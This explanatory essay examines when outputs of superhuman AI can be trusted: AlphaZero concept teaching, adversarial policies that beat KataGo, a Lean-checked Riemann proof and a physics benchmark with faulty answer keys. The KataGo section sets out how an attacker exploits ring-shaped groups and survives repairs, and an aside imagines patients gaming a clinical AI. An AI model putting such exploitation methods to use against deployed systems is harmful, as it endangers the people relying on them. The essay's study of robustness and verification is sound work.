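Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation over 13 concepts, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, gives at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

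A bigger problem is that the study of grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started looking for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who always look for surprising ideas. They could have tested this by showing other grandmasters equally surprising moves based on unrelated concepts. They made a similar comparison when they trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with people.

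A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually better, but the study didn't measure whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. The study suggests that experts can learn to predict some of a superhuman program's unfamiliar choices from examples, but it provides little evidence of how much of the program's knowledge they could learn. The researchers had already discarded most of the candidate concepts, and even with the remaining ones, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying a concept but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

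Some of the divergence may come from different opponents and incentives rather than superior knowledge. AlphaZero learned against an opponent as strong as itself, whereas a person may choose a slightly worse move that is more likely to confuse a human opponent. People also simplify winning positions to save time and energy, but AlphaZero's training did not reward winning quickly. A player who copied AlphaZero's slow, complicated plans might therefore do worse, even though those plans are better for AlphaZero.

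### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free program, plays the board game Go far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo was set to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

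The new program loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounding and capturing the ring. A human player would see the danger and save the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo player online, and even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

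David Wu, KataGo's developer, then added positions with rings to KataGo's training. The improved KataGo defended well against the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of network. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each program when the program searched 65,536 steps per move.

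| Repair | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Adding rings to KataGo's training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers used rings. The repaired programs had learned to handle the kinds of ring they had seen in training, but not others that a person would find just as easy. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The repairs made some attacks harder, and more search usually helped. But circular groups are still among the problems David Wu discusses in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

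### Why the skill and the blind spot go together

KataGo is still an excellent player. Wang and colleagues published the attack after people had used KataGo for about three years, and they knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo probably learned to judge whether a group will survive by a method that works for almost every group but fails for rings.

Researchers don't know exactly what KataGo learned, but a hypothetical counting method shows how it could misjudge a ring of stones. Suppose the network counts the empty points around a group by passing a running total from each stone to the next. This counts each point once in a line of stones, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and be added again, so the network could count eight empty points around a group that has four. KataGo would then overestimate how many moves it had to save a ring that its opponent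 could capture in four.

The same method would also explain much of the program's strength. It is fast enough for the program to evaluate thousands of positions before choosing a move, and it is accurate for nearly all of them. If rings decided one game in a thousand, the mistake would barely affect the program's average results. But an opponent who can build a ring in every game can use the mistake to win reliably.

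Training against itself may also have kept KataGo's weakness hidden. When both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the program never loses the game that would have corrected the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness.

Familiar reasoning has blind spots too. The chess experts missed the three-move checkmate because of a pattern they knew well, and recognising patterns is a large part of what makes them experts. But chess teachers know that players get stuck on familiar ideas, while hardly anyone would have guessed that a superhuman Go program could lose a group that a beginner could save. This supports Keswani and colleagues' claim that people can more easily foresee the failures of familiar reasoning.

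Users may not need to share a program's reasoning to use it safely. Now that players know about rings, they can watch for them when they use KataGo to analyse a game. But a research team had to find the weakness first, using a large amount of computing. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures could be disastrous in self-driving cars or automated trading. A program used in a clinic has fewer opponents than one that plays Go, but a patient who wants a certain drug might learn which answers produce a prescription. New equipment or a new disease could also accidentally produce the rare cases in which the program fails.

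### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof itself as code for Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step. The code is 17 million lines long.

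The communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

1. The formal statement in the library really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in the library.
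4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written in different programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. For example, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a false proof until its developers fixed it.

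None of these checks depends on how Claude searched for the proof. The proof would be equally correct whether Claude reasoned like a number theorist or tried millions of ideas that no mathematician would consider. People still had to judge whether the formal statement means what Riemann meant, because a computer can correctly prove the wrong theorem. But that statement is short enough for experts to read. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) also described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

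Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with AI's help, but its main argument still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't fully prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard drew a similar distinction after Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved decades earlier. Buzzard compiled the code himself and said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they need to understand the ideas in the proof to work on the next problem without help.

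### When the experts' answers are wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The experts who supplied the problems also supplied the answers, mostly numbers that would be very hard to guess.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked again with the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Physics tests have had this problem before. The full title of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) refers to "broken evaluations" revealed by expert re-grading.

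If the researchers had defined a right answer as one that agreed with the experts, they would have counted Astra's best work as failure. They could correct the marks because experts could recheck each calculation and find the mistake. A radiologist and an AI that disagree about a faint shadow may have no comparable steps to recheck.

This kind of correction can miss shared errors, because people usually recheck an answer only when there is a disagreement. If Astra and an expert had both relied on the same faulty formula from a published paper, they could have reached the same wrong number, and it would have counted as correct.

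A correct number is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a checked proof. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, points out that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. Chandra and colleagues describe two weaker models that applied formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space to a four-dimensional problem. On the original problem, the same formulas would have given the right answer, but that answer wouldn't have shown whether the models knew when the formulas apply.

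Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues add that physicists calculate only late in their research, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. There is no answer key for these choices, and in the team's experience current models are less good at making them.

### One checked answer and the next case

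A person who can check an answer doesn't need to trust whatever produced it. If a clinic could check every recommendation as reliably as Lean checks mathematical proofs, it could use an AI that was wrong nine times out of ten and throw away the bad ones. The AI's reasoning would affect how much time the clinic wasted, but not whether patients got the right treatment.

When people can't check every answer, they check some and trust the rest. A score of 49 out of 50 is good evidence about similar problems, though the 95% confidence interval for the long-run error rate still runs from almost zero to about 11%. The score is much weaker evidence about problems of a different kind. KataGo had a far longer record than Astra, but that record was almost no evidence of how it would handle rings, because ordinary games rarely contained them. KataGo's confidence gave little warning either, since it typically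 stayed high through most of each game that KataGo lost to this attack.

For the same reason, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that Claude's next proof will be correct, so mathematicians will check that one in Lean as well. A doctor who has followed an AI's good advice a hundred times has no such program to check its advice about the next patient.

Many important decisions cannot be checked quickly. A surgeon may have to wait a year or two to learn whether a new knee relieved a patient's pain. A doctor who prescribes a cholesterol drug may never learn whether it prevented a heart attack in that patient, and a judge may never learn whether jailing a defendant prevented a crime. A self-driving car's mistake may become clear within a second, but only after the car has hit a cyclist.

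Sometimes people can check only one of the possible answers. If an AI reports a tumour, a biopsy can show whether it is right before anyone operates. If it reports a clear scan, the patient usually goes home without a biopsy, and a missed tumour may not be found for months.

It may be possible to check parts of a decision even when nobody can check the whole. For example, before a transplant, a hospital can test whether a kidney is compatible with the intended recipient, but not whether that patient was the right one to choose.
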